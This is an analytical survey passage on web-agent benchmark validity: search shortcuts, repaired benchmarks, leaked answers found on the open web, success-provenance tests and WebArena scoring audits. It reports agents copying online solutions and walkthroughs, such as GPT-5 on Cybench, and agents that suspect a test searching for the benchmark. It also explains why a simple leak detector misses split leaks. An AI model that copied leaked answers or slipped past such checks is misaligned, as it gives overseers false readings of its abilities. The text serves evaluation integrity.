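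An agent may not need to search for some tasks. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks ask for common facts, such as the men's 100 metres world record, that a language model may have memorized or that a simple query would return.

### The same agents on Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on tasks that were more varied and harder to solve with search. They checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. For the new benchmark's 300 tasks, they wrote 75 from scratch, rewrote 24, and took the rest unchanged from earlier collections. A task is easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need more than ten.

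The simple search agent passed 22 of 100 tasks from the new benchmark. It solved nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

The team then tested six full web agents on all 300 tasks. They started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. The table also shows the scores that WebJudge, the team's own LLM judge, gave the same runs.

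| Agent | Score from people | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | Developer's WebVoyager score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 87% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | – |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | – |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | – |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 73.2% |

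Of the three agents with a WebVoyager score in the table, Browser Use had the highest, but on the new benchmark it scored less than half as much as Operator and no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The conditions were not equal, however. Xue and colleagues limited SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E to 25 steps to control costs, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 had 50, and Operator often took more than 100 screenshots on a single task. The 25-step limit probably caused some failures on hard tasks, but it should have been enough for most of the easy ones.

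WebJudge lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent met every requirement. It agreed with the human verdicts on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. A version that used a small model trained to pick the screenshots reached 87.0%. WebVoyager's judging method agreed on 73.9% with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini. Its main weakness was that it relied on agents' final answers, which sometimes described things the agent hadn't done.

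This is lower than the 85.3% agreement that He and colleagues measured when they tested their judge on their own agent, whose runs lasted at most 15 steps. Xue and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy fell as runs became longer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

WebJudge is also strict about how an agent gets its results, which makes it a better test of navigation than of usefulness. If a task asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the run fails, even if the item it finds would satisfy the user. An agent that types every requirement into a search box instead of using the site's filters also fails, on the grounds that such a search can't guarantee the results meet those requirements.

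Another team's tests also produced low scores. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later runs on Online-Mind2Web, using newer models with SeeAct and Browser Use. The best result was 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5. Browser Use's best was 40.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4, at about nine times the cost.

Browser Use has reported a much better result, with only a "few failures" on the full 300 tasks. It attributes these failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and pages that had changed. The company says many developers remove tasks they consider impossible before reporting a score, as it had done on WebVoyager.

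### Emergence WebVoyager's rules

Akkil and colleagues repaired WebVoyager instead of replacing it. Two annotators reviewed all 643 tasks, and the team identified 11 problems with how the tasks were written or how developers ran them. The revised benchmark has 535 tasks, with 35 for each website and 45 for search engines.

The new wording names the website the agent must use. In the original, the agent started on a particular site but could go elsewhere if it got stuck. An agent that finds a vegetarian lasagne recipe on a site other than Allrecipes now fails, however good the recipe is. Akkil and colleagues argue that this is realistic because companies often restrict agents to approved sites, but a person at home would probably be happy with a recipe from either site.

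Other changes remove ambiguity. Where the original told the agent to "book" a hotel but only required it to find one, the new task uses "find". A script fills in dates a set number of days ahead, so a hotel search always covers a stay about three weeks away. A task about locksmiths now covers those open at 10 a.m. rather than those currently open, so the answer no longer depends on when the test runs.

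The rules allow a person to step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. The tester may repeat a run only if something outside the agent clearly caused the failure, such as a site outage or a rate limit. Agent mistakes and bugs in the agent's software don't qualify for a retry. The team also recommends running every test from a US IP address.

Each task has written scoring criteria that specify which answers are acceptable and what the agent must do on the site. Two researchers reviewed each task independently, and the annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. He et al. had reported a kappa of 0.7 between their human judges before discussion, but kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so we can't compare the two numbers directly. High agreement shows that people applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

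Under these rules, Operator passed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. It passed every task on Apple's site but 35% on Booking's. Individual tasks took from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes.

This gap doesn't measure how far OpenAI's score was inflated, because Akkil and colleagues also made the benchmark harder. They replaced tasks that barely needed a browser with more demanding ones. For example, they removed the question about the 100 metres record and added a task in which the agent must find an Adobe earnings release and extract a forecast from it.

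The replacement tasks probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Suppose they make up 15% of the new set. Even if Operator failed all of them and would have passed every task they replaced, its score would, by this rough calculation, fall from 87% to 72%, which is still above 68.6%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the site restriction, stricter judging, changes to the websites or to Operator, or chance.

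The team works at Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor to Operator. The team published its tasks and annotation tool, so others can check the result. But it tested only Operator, so we don't know whether the new rules would change the ranking of agents or just lower every score.

### Browser Use on WebDS

The largest drop comes from *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a different kind of task. It contains 870 data-science tasks on 29 websites. Many require the agent to find data, analyze it and then produce a report or post the result. In one, the agent must use a health agency's data file to calculate the average number of people who fell ill in each period, then post the answer on Reddit.

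Hsu and colleagues contrast Browser Use's roughly 80% on WebVoyager with about 15% on WebDS. The paper quotes WebVoyager scores between 80% and 89% for Browser Use, apparently from other people's reports. Its detailed WebDS results are 12.9% with GPT-4o, 13.2% with the open model Qwen2.5-72B and 22.2% with the newer GPT-5.1. Six people with data-science experience, given up to 30 minutes per WebDS task, succeeded about 90% of the time, so most of the tasks they attempted were possible.

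The team names shortcut-taking as one of the causes of the low scores, but these shortcuts are different from the ones discussed so far. In one example, an agent had to find how many releases a musician had on the database MusicBrainz. When it couldn't get the number there, it searched the web and gave a total from Wikipedia, which counts releases differently. The answer was wrong, so the agent failed the task.

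Hsu and colleagues classify this behaviour as effort allocation, along with other cases where an agent did too little or too much work. The category covers 12.6% of the failed runs they examined. In 40.2%, the agent reached the relevant information but misread it, left it out or used it wrongly, and in 28.8% it misunderstood the request. Shortcuts therefore explain only a small part of the low score on WebDS. On WebVoyager, they could instead raise a score, because a quick search often finds the right answer.

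### Harder tasks, lenient scoring or shortcuts

The best-supported explanation for Operator's lower score on Online-Mind2Web is that the tasks are harder than WebVoyager's. Operator was told not to use Google, and people judged its runs, yet it passed 83.1% of the easy tasks, close to the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Claude Computer Use 3.7 passed 90.4% of the easy tasks. The average success rate of all six agents fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. If WebVoyager consists mostly of easy tasks, Operator could have earned most of its score without shortcuts. OpenAI described most of WebVoyager's tasks as "relatively simple" when it announced the result in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025).

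Lenient scoring probably added to the gap between OpenAI's 87% and the 68.6% on Emergence WebVoyager. OpenAI used GPT-4o as its judge, and in tests by Xue and colleagues, WebJudge with GPT-4o scored Operator 10.5 points higher than human evaluators did. An error of that size would account for more than half of the gap. This is only a rough indication, because OpenAI used WebVoyager's judging method rather than WebJudge's, and the tasks were different.

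Scoring matters more for Browser Use, but it can't explain the whole gap between its two results. WebVoyager's judging method, with GPT-4o, disagreed with people on 28.7% of Browser Use's runs on Online-Mind2Web. Even if every disagreement had been a wrong pass, the score would have been too high by 28.7 points, about half of the 59-point gap. The review of only the runs not marked as successes may also have widened the gap, and so may the 25-step limit. On WebDS, the drop of more than 65 points is far too large for judging errors of this size to explain, and the tasks demand skills that WebVoyager hardly tests.

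The simple search agent shows that search is enough to solve about half of WebVoyager's tasks, but it doesn't show how often Browser Use or Operator relied on search, or whether they would have failed without it. An agent that can operate Booking's calendar may still use Google when that is quicker. Testing the same agent on the same tasks with and without search would separate the effect of shortcuts from that of difficulty, but none of the three re-measurements did this.

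Trajectories could at least show how common the shortcut was. Skyvern published its entire WebVoyager run, including the agent's actions on each task, so anyone could count the tasks the agent passed by using a search engine when the task was meant for another site.

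## Agents that find the benchmark's answers on the open web

Search engines index published benchmarks, so when an agent searches for the facts a task requires, the results can include the task itself, sometimes with its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which mainly affects benchmarks that let agents use the open web, such as AssistantBench and BrowseComp. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

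An agent may find a benchmark's answers just by pasting a question into a search engine, without breaking into anything or looking for the benchmark. An answer found this way is still privileged information.

### How a lookup differs from memorization

A model can also reproduce an answer because its training data contained the benchmark. The trajectory may then show nothing unusual, since the agent just answers or goes straight to the right page. Auditors have to rely on indirect evidence, and the developer can't easily remove what the model has learned.

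An agent that looks up an answer does so during the run. If the harness records the agent's queries and the pages it opened, an auditor can find the step where the answer appeared, block that page and repeat the run.

Whether an agent finds the answers also depends on things outside the model, such as the search engine and the date. The same model could score higher a year later because more people have posted the answers. A model can look up answers to a benchmark released after its training ended, even though it can't have memorized them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found leaks even for newer benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They attribute the leaks mainly to research papers, sites that host datasets, and forums.

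The trace can be incomplete. Commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of pages, without their queries or intermediate steps. Search result previews can also contain the answer, so the agent may never open the page that leaked it.

Published trajectories may also leak answers, because the log of a successful run contains the answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shares all its logs on Hugging Face. This helps auditors, but anyone who publishes logs has to keep the text of the logs out of search results.

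### How often agents find the answers

The leaderboard's team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They inspected some of the logs with Docent, a tool in which a language model reads transcripts and flags those that match a written description. One description covered cheating, and its example for AssistantBench was an agent that opens a dataset page and copies the answer.

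The inspection covered 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about a tenth of all the runs. In eight cases, all on AssistantBench, an agent came across a reference answer, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper posted online. The other three benchmarks cover scientific code and simulated airline customer service, which give agents less reason to search the web.

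The paper doesn't report how these eight cases affected scores, but it describes three of them. In two, the agent found the answer but didn't use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in the dataset and continued without it, and GPT-4.1 found it in a summary of a paper and decided not to use it. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. Eight cases are weak support for the introduction's claim that "many agents" take the shortcut of looking up the answer.

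Eight is probably an undercount. The team checked samples of flagged runs to see whether the flags were correct, but it didn't measure how many cases Docent missed, and the samples didn't test the cheating description. It also didn't inspect logs from GAIA or Online-Mind2Web, where agents use the live web too. For GAIA and AssistantBench, it used the public test sets instead of the private ones behind the official leaderboards. GAIA is therefore an obvious place to look for more cases of agents looking up answers, even aside from the Berkeley team's claim of a 98% exploit score there.

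The inspection's most serious discovery was that the official agent for the airline benchmark had real test examples in its prompt, so every model that used it received them without searching. The team noticed this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and then discarded the results.

The logs also show that conflicting instructions lowered scores. AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the harness told them to give an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some agents wrote an explanation of what was missing, and the scorer treated it as an answer.

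NIST, the US standards agency, found clearer cases of copying when it reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges taken from past competitions. Three times, GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution or walkthrough it had found online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. The reviewers found no such cases for nine other models.

Lookups are much more common on old exam questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. They used a language model to judge whether a page the agent had retrieved gave away the answer. The percentages in the third column are calculated from their counts.

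| Question set | Questions | Agent found the answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
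| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA's rate of 24% is a poor guide to newer web-agent benchmarks because exam-preparation sites and forums have copied its questions for years. The rates for the other sets may be slightly too low, since the judge raised no false alarms but missed about one leak in six when compared with human reviewers on Medbullets.

### What a found answer does to the score

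On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after. Part of this increase comes from counting steps with no provisional answer as wrong. After retrieving the answer, some agents first chose the wrong option because the website listed the options in a different order, then corrected themselves a step or two later.

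The effect on the total score is smaller and harder to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious web address (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can't have added more than about two percentage points. The rest of the difference could reflect differences in difficulty, help from less direct leaks, or chance.

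Suspicious addresses are weak evidence by themselves. On two of the six sets, the agent did worse on questions whose search results contained such an address than on other questions. A page on a dataset site may not contain the question, or may contain the question but not the answer.

Even opening a page that contains the answer may barely change an agent's score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can explain at most a small part of its score.

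Researchers at Scale AI found a similarly small overall effect on three other question sets. According to Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*, agents found on Hugging Face datasets containing the answers to about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which is less than half a point on the full benchmark. However, the researchers thought the agents probably had other sources of leaked answers.

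The corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 show that benchmark scores depend on how leaked answers are handled. Anthropic tested the model on BrowseComp both as a single agent and as a coordinating agent that assigned research to subagents, which could search, open pages and run code. In March 2026, the company lowered both scores after improving its method for detecting cheating.

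In the multi-agent test, the new method flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the model answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, the new method flagged three solutions that the old one missed. Anthropic marked all three as wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Both corrections removed three passes, but the single-agent correction marked leaked solutions as wrong, while the multi-agent correction reran the affected questions. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent solutions as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%, and eight questions that the model could apparently answer without the leak would have counted as failures. The corrected single-agent score may be slightly too low for the same reason. However, one rerun per question is weak evidence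 of whether the model can answer without the leak, since agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The system card calls the flagged cases "unintended solutions" and doesn't describe what the model did in each run. It links to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent that suspects its question comes from a benchmark can search for the benchmark deliberately, instead of coming across leaked answers by accident while researching the question.

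### Success provenance

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) uses the term "success provenance" for information about whether a pass depended on the leaked answer. A list of leaks does not provide this information, and neither does a comparison of leaked and unleaked questions. To establish success provenance, an auditor asks whether the information the benchmark allowed was enough for the agent to succeed, and whether anything the agent acquired during the run changed that.

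The test runs the same agent on the same question under three conditions. In the clean condition, the agent has only the permitted information. In the gold condition, one of the sources it can find also contains the correct answer. In the sham condition, that source instead contains a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

One question is who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the clean condition, the agent named the wrong people. In the gold condition, it found a source that listed Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly. In the sham condition, the source listed a different name, and the agent repeated it.

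The gold score minus the clean score measures how much access to the answer raises the result. The gold score minus the sham score shows whether the agent's success depends on the correct value. The second comparison is needed because an extra document could change an agent's behaviour whatever it contained.

Luo and Peng used 135 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They gave each model four interfaces to the same document store, for 540 runs per condition.

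| Model | Clean | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Planting the correct answer raised scores by 11 to 18 points. Agents scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer planted than with a wrong one, a larger gap because the wrong answer also misled them on questions they could otherwise answer. The increase of 11 to 18 points is therefore the better estimate of how much a leak inflates a score, while the larger gap is better evidence that agents used the planted value.

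The leak also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B in the clean condition but 0.6 points lower when both could find the answers, a gap too small to show that the order reversed.

In a further experiment, Luo and Peng split the leak between two sources. One linked the question to a meaningless code, and the other gave the name the code stood for. Agents could combine the two, and they still scored higher with the correct version than with the wrong one, by 12 points for Llama and 15 for Qwen2.5-32B.

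A simple detector failed on the split leak. For each source s, the detector computes r_q(s), the share of the question's words that appear in it, and r_a(s), the share of the words in the agent's answer that do. The run's score is the highest value of r_q(s) × r_a(s) across sources. When one source contained the whole leak, the leak-dependent run scored higher in 93% to 97% of random pairings with an honest success. With the split leak, the figure fell to 38% for Llama and 14% for Qwen2.5-32B, which is worse than guessing. An auditor who looks only for pages containing both the question and the answer could miss leaks from a benchmark that stores its answers in a separate file.

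A leaked answer can also lower a score. In another version, the planted source gave the correct answer under an alternative name, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.5 points below its clean result on 38 questions. This was probably partly because the scorer didn't accept some of those names.

These experiments establish that leaked answers can cause agents to succeed, but they don't measure how much leaks inflate published scores. The team planted the answers, used fairly small open models and limited each run to eight steps. A stronger agent might copy less often because it checks its sources, or it might find more leaks.

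### When an agent sees the answer and also works it out

In an invented example, an agent must find the opening year of the museum in the home town of the engineer who designed the Larkfield Viaduct. The agent pastes the question into a search engine, and the second result is a copy of the benchmark whose preview gives the answer as 1974. The agent then looks up the viaduct, identifies the engineer and her home town, and opens the museum's history page, which also gives 1974. It submits that answer and passes.

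The trajectory provides some evidence of whether the agent relied on the leaked answer. If the agent next searched for "museum opened 1974", it was using the leak to guide its search. If it worked through the viaduct, the engineer and the town in order, it had independent support for its answer, but it may still have used the leak. For example, the museum's page might also say that the building dates from 1971, and the agent may have known to choose 1974 only because it had already seen that year.

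The auditor can learn more by repeating the run, say ten times under each of two conditions. In one, the harness removes every known copy of the benchmark from the search results. In the other, it leaves the copy in place but changes the year to 1968.

| Copy removed | Copy changed to 1968 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually answers 1974 | Usually answers 1974 | The pass did not depend on the leak |
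| Usually answers 1974 | Usually answers 1968 | The agent can do the task but copies when it can |
| Rarely answers 1974 | Usually answers 1968 | The pass depended on the leaked answer |
| Rarely answers 1974 | Usually answers 1974 | The copy helped in another way, perhaps by naming the sources |

The second result means the agent has the ability that the question tests, so counting a pass gives a fair estimate of its ability, even if it copied the answer in the original run. But an auditor who wants to know how the agent behaves would still record the copying.

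Reruns show what an agent tends to do, not what caused a particular pass in the past. Luo and Peng make the same distinction, using individual runs as examples and basing their conclusions on averages over many questions. Auditors can keep the number of runs manageable by applying the procedure only to suspicious passes. For the 11 solutions flagged in Anthropic's multi-agent test, ten runs under each of the two conditions would take 220 runs, compared with 1,266 to run the whole benchmark once.

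### Blocklists, withheld answers and canary strings

A blocklist stops the agent's tools from opening certain addresses. Anthropic published the list of 27 patterns it used for Humanity's Last Exam. The harness converts each address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks the address if it contains any of the patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and the study site Course Hero, while others cover a single page, such as a social media post or discussion thread.

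Blocking individual pages only works for leaks that someone has already found, and a copy of a blocked page at another address still gets through. Blocking whole sites catches more copies but can also block legitimate sources, so an agent may fail a task only because it couldn't reach a source it needed.

Anthropic therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript from the Humanity's Last Exam runs that used web search. People checked the cases it flagged, and Anthropic counted an answer as wrong if they confirmed that the model had found the benchmark's answer online. An improved version of the check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. NIST recommends using AI tools to review transcripts because spot checks can miss behaviour this rare.

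Benchmark makers can withhold the answers and score submissions themselves. This keeps the official answers off the web, but people who know the questions can still solve them and post their answers. Withholding the official answers also makes errors in them harder for outsiders to find. If the makers keep the questions private as well, outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair.

Encrypting a published answer file is less secure than not publishing it. Encryption hides the text from search engines and careless data collection, but other researchers need a way to decrypt the file. If the instructions are public, an agent that can run code may be able to follow them.

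Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search. This can exclude known copies of the benchmark, but the test then no longer covers the live web. A restricted collection can still contain leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. These may not all be leaks in the usual sense, since a competent researcher would also find the relevant article.

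A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can recognize the files and exclude them from training data. It works only if developers filter for it and copies of the benchmark retain it, and a student who retypes a question on a forum will leave it out.

Canary strings can block lookups only if the harness checks for them. A harness could discard any retrieved page that contains the string, which would catch complete copies at addresses that aren't on any blocklist. It would still miss papers that quote a single question and solutions that people wrote themselves. Without this filter, the string could even help an agent looking for the answers by confirming that it has found the benchmark.

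## WebArena re-audited: wrong passes and wrong failures

Even when no answers leak, WebArena's checks fail some agents that did the task and pass some that didn't, usually because an instruction was vague or a check covered too little. Several teams have reviewed tasks or recordings of agent runs to find out how often this happens. Wrong failures are much better documented than wrong passes, because two of the three main studies of recorded runs looked only at runs scored as failures.

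### Repairs to the tasks and checks

The most thorough repair is *WebArena Verified*. A team at the business software company ServiceNow reviewed all 812 tasks by hand, along with their reference answers and checks. Shuyan Zhou and Graham Neubig, who co-wrote the WebArena paper, advised the team.

Some instructions didn't specify the answer's format. In one example from ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* documentation, the task asked for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. One leaderboard agent replied with a sentence giving the street, town, county and postcode of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport. Other agents understood "full address" differently. The repaired task asks for each airport's name, state and zip code. A clearer format would not have made the leaderboard agent's reply pass, because the sample answer lists two airports and the agent named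 only one.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more laborious web tasks, also reports that WebArena's vague instructions often cause reasonable answers to fail.

In the repaired benchmark, agents reply in a fixed structure with separate fields for the kind of operation, the outcome and any data they found. The verifier converts values to a standard form according to their type before comparing them. In a task that asks for monthly order counts, for example, "Jan" and "January" both match. Differently formatted dates, prices and map coordinates also match. The comparison is otherwise exact, so a long list of guesses should fail.

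The team also removed the LLM judge, which meant rewriting tasks that had no single correct answer. One task asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. This is easier to score consistently, but an agent can now solve the task by filtering on the star rating, without understanding what customers disliked, as the original required.

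Requiring agents to report the operation and outcome prevents some wrong passes. Under some of the original checks, an agent asked for a figure from a sales report could pass by opening the report without giving the figure. An agent could also pass a navigation task if it ran out of steps while the right page happened to be open, even if it hadn't recognized that it had finished. Both now fail, though the second case is debatable, since a user who asked to see the page would have it on the screen.

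For impossible tasks, agents must now choose a specific error code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of just replying "N/A". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* estimates that a guess among M possible codes will be right about once in M attempts. That holds only if the guesses are random or the correct codes are evenly distributed. If most impossible tasks ask for information that doesn't exist, an agent that always replies "not found" will be right much more often.

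The verifier now checks navigation tasks and tasks that change something by examining the requests the browser sent to the website. These requests don't depend on the page's layout, so a redesign is less likely to break the check. Researchers can also use the recorded requests to rescore old runs without restarting the websites. Each result includes the benchmark version and checksums (short codes calculated from the task data and scoring code), so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same test.

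Faults in the scoring software can also look like agent failures. WebArena Verified records such faults as errors, and *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, does the same instead of giving the agent a zero.

### What the repairs changed

*WebArena Verified* reduced wrong failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent evaluated. This could mean 11% of the wrong failures or 11 percentage points. The error codes and exact comparisons should also prevent some wrong passes, but the paper doesn't report how many. The effect could be larger or smaller for other agents, depending on how they phrase their answers.

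The team recommends averaging results by task template and reporting 95% confidence intervals. An agent that can solve one task from a template can often solve the others, so averaging by template prevents a template with many tasks from dominating the score.

A smaller test, WebArena Verified Hard, has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the *WebArena Verified* software package. The 137-task version reduces the cost of an evaluation by 83%. Two scores labeled WebArena Verified Hard may therefore come from substantially different sets of tasks.

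### Evidence of wrong passes

Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a clear wrong pass while developing the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a list of questions for testing whether a benchmark's tasks and scoring are sound. Asked how long a journey would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes". The correct answer was 63 minutes, but WebArena's LLM judge accepted the reply. The agent had made an ordinary mistake and had not exploited anything.

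Wrong passes can also come from changes an earlier run left on a website. If one agent subscribes to a forum and nobody resets the site, the next agent may pass the same task without doing anything. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of how web agents should represent pages, found six successes of this kind in its own results. Counting them as failures reversed one of its verdicts. The study found none in 37 WebArena runs, but calls this a lower bound. Even if the 37 had been a random sample and the audit had missed nothing, the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

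*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 1,302 trajectories produced by four language models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. An expert reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself unnecessarily. The study then compared the experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checks and 12 LLM judges.

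The benchmarks' rule-based checks had a recall of 55.9%, meaning they passed 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful and wrongly failed the other 44% or so. Their precision, the share of passed runs that experts considered successful, was 83.8%, so about one pass in six was wrong. On WebArena, precision was 79.0%, or about one wrong pass in five.

Overall, the rule-based checks recorded roughly two passes for every three real successes, so Lù and colleagues conclude that such checks tend to under-report success. But this is an average over several benchmarks and models from 2025, and a raw WebArena score can still overstate what a particular agent can do. An agent that often gives long, vague answers may gain more from loose text matching than it loses to strict checks.

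Experts can also define success more broadly than the task's writer intended. If an agent finds the right product but omits a required detail from its reply, one expert might pass the run and another might fail it. The experts' verdicts are still better evidence than the raw scores, because the experts considered the whole run.

### How accurate are LLM judges?

LLM judges can recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, which should reduce wrong failures. They are less reliable at rejecting failed runs. The best judge that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision of 69.8%, meaning experts had marked about three in ten of the runs it passed as failures. No single model was the best judge on every benchmark.

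This is compatible with the 85.7% agreement that WebJudge reached with human reviewers on Online-Mind2Web. The two studies used different judges and tasks, and agreement is a different measure from precision. When most runs fail, a judge can agree with reviewers most of the time and still inflate the success rate considerably. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 25, and a judge passes 22 of the 25 successful runs and 10 of the 75 failures. The judge agrees with the reviewers on 87 runs, but only 22 of its 32 passes are correct, a precision of 69%, and it reports a success rate of 32% instead of 25%.

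Agreement between two automatic methods is even weaker evidence. *TimeWarp* scored its teacher trajectories, the example runs used to train agents, with both fixed checks and GPT-5.1, and the two agreed 99.87% of the time. This suggests that the checks rarely disagree with a model on clean examples, but teacher trajectories are probably mostly successful, so the agreement is little evidence of how either method handles an agent that almost completes a task. An incorrect reference answer could also mislead both methods.

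A judge's verdicts depend on the definition of success as well as on how many screenshots it sees. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), a judge assessed the same recorded runs under two success rules, and the reported gap between the agents changed. This can happen even when neither rule is wrong. For example, one may require the agent to follow every condition in the task, while the other requires only a useful result. Calling a judge "85% accurate" therefore means little without the rule that the human reviewers used.

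### The audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published an audit of runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They selected 158 public trajectories by quota so that no single agent would dominate the sample. They set eight aside to refine their labelling instructions and analyzed the other 150. The web trajectories came from AgentRewardBench, and 57 desktop trajectories came from OSWorld.

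Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Each decided whether the agent had really failed, the verifier was wrong, the task was broken or the evidence was insufficient, and chose a reason for each real failure. The models disagreed about the verdict or the reason in 74 runs, almost half of the sample. Two groups of people then independently reviewed those 74, along with 30 on which the models had agreed. Only the models reviewed the remaining 46, so an error that both made there would have gone unnoticed.

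| Benchmark | Runs | Real failures | Verifier wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The verifier caused wrong failures in 10.7% of the 150 cases, and broken tasks caused them in 4.7%. On the four web benchmarks, 13 of 93 failures (14.0%) were wrong.

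In one WebArena run, the agent had to look through the top ten posts in a books forum and find those that recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the answer check marked the run as a failure. A desktop task in OSWorld asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Both agents got a zero, but only the first had done what the user wanted. The second run doesn't show whether that agent could have read the battery level on a machine that had battery data.

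WorkArena had no confirmed wrong failures. Its verifier checks specific fields in business records, which is probably less ambiguous than comparing written answers. But both samples are small, with 24 runs for WorkArena and 23 for WebArena. Treating the WebArena runs as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 42% for the share of failures that the verifier got wrong.

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they can't be added directly to a benchmark score. If an agent fails 40% of tasks and the verifier was wrong about 10.7% of those failures, correcting the errors raises the agent's score by about four points. Dong and colleagues used trajectories from the same collection as Lù and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that WebArena's checks are too strict.

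### Corrected scores on WebArena-Lite

In a later audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) examined a larger selection of 165 WebArena tasks and reported corrected scores. They ran GPT 5.5 under four conditions and the smaller open model Qwen3.5 9B under two.

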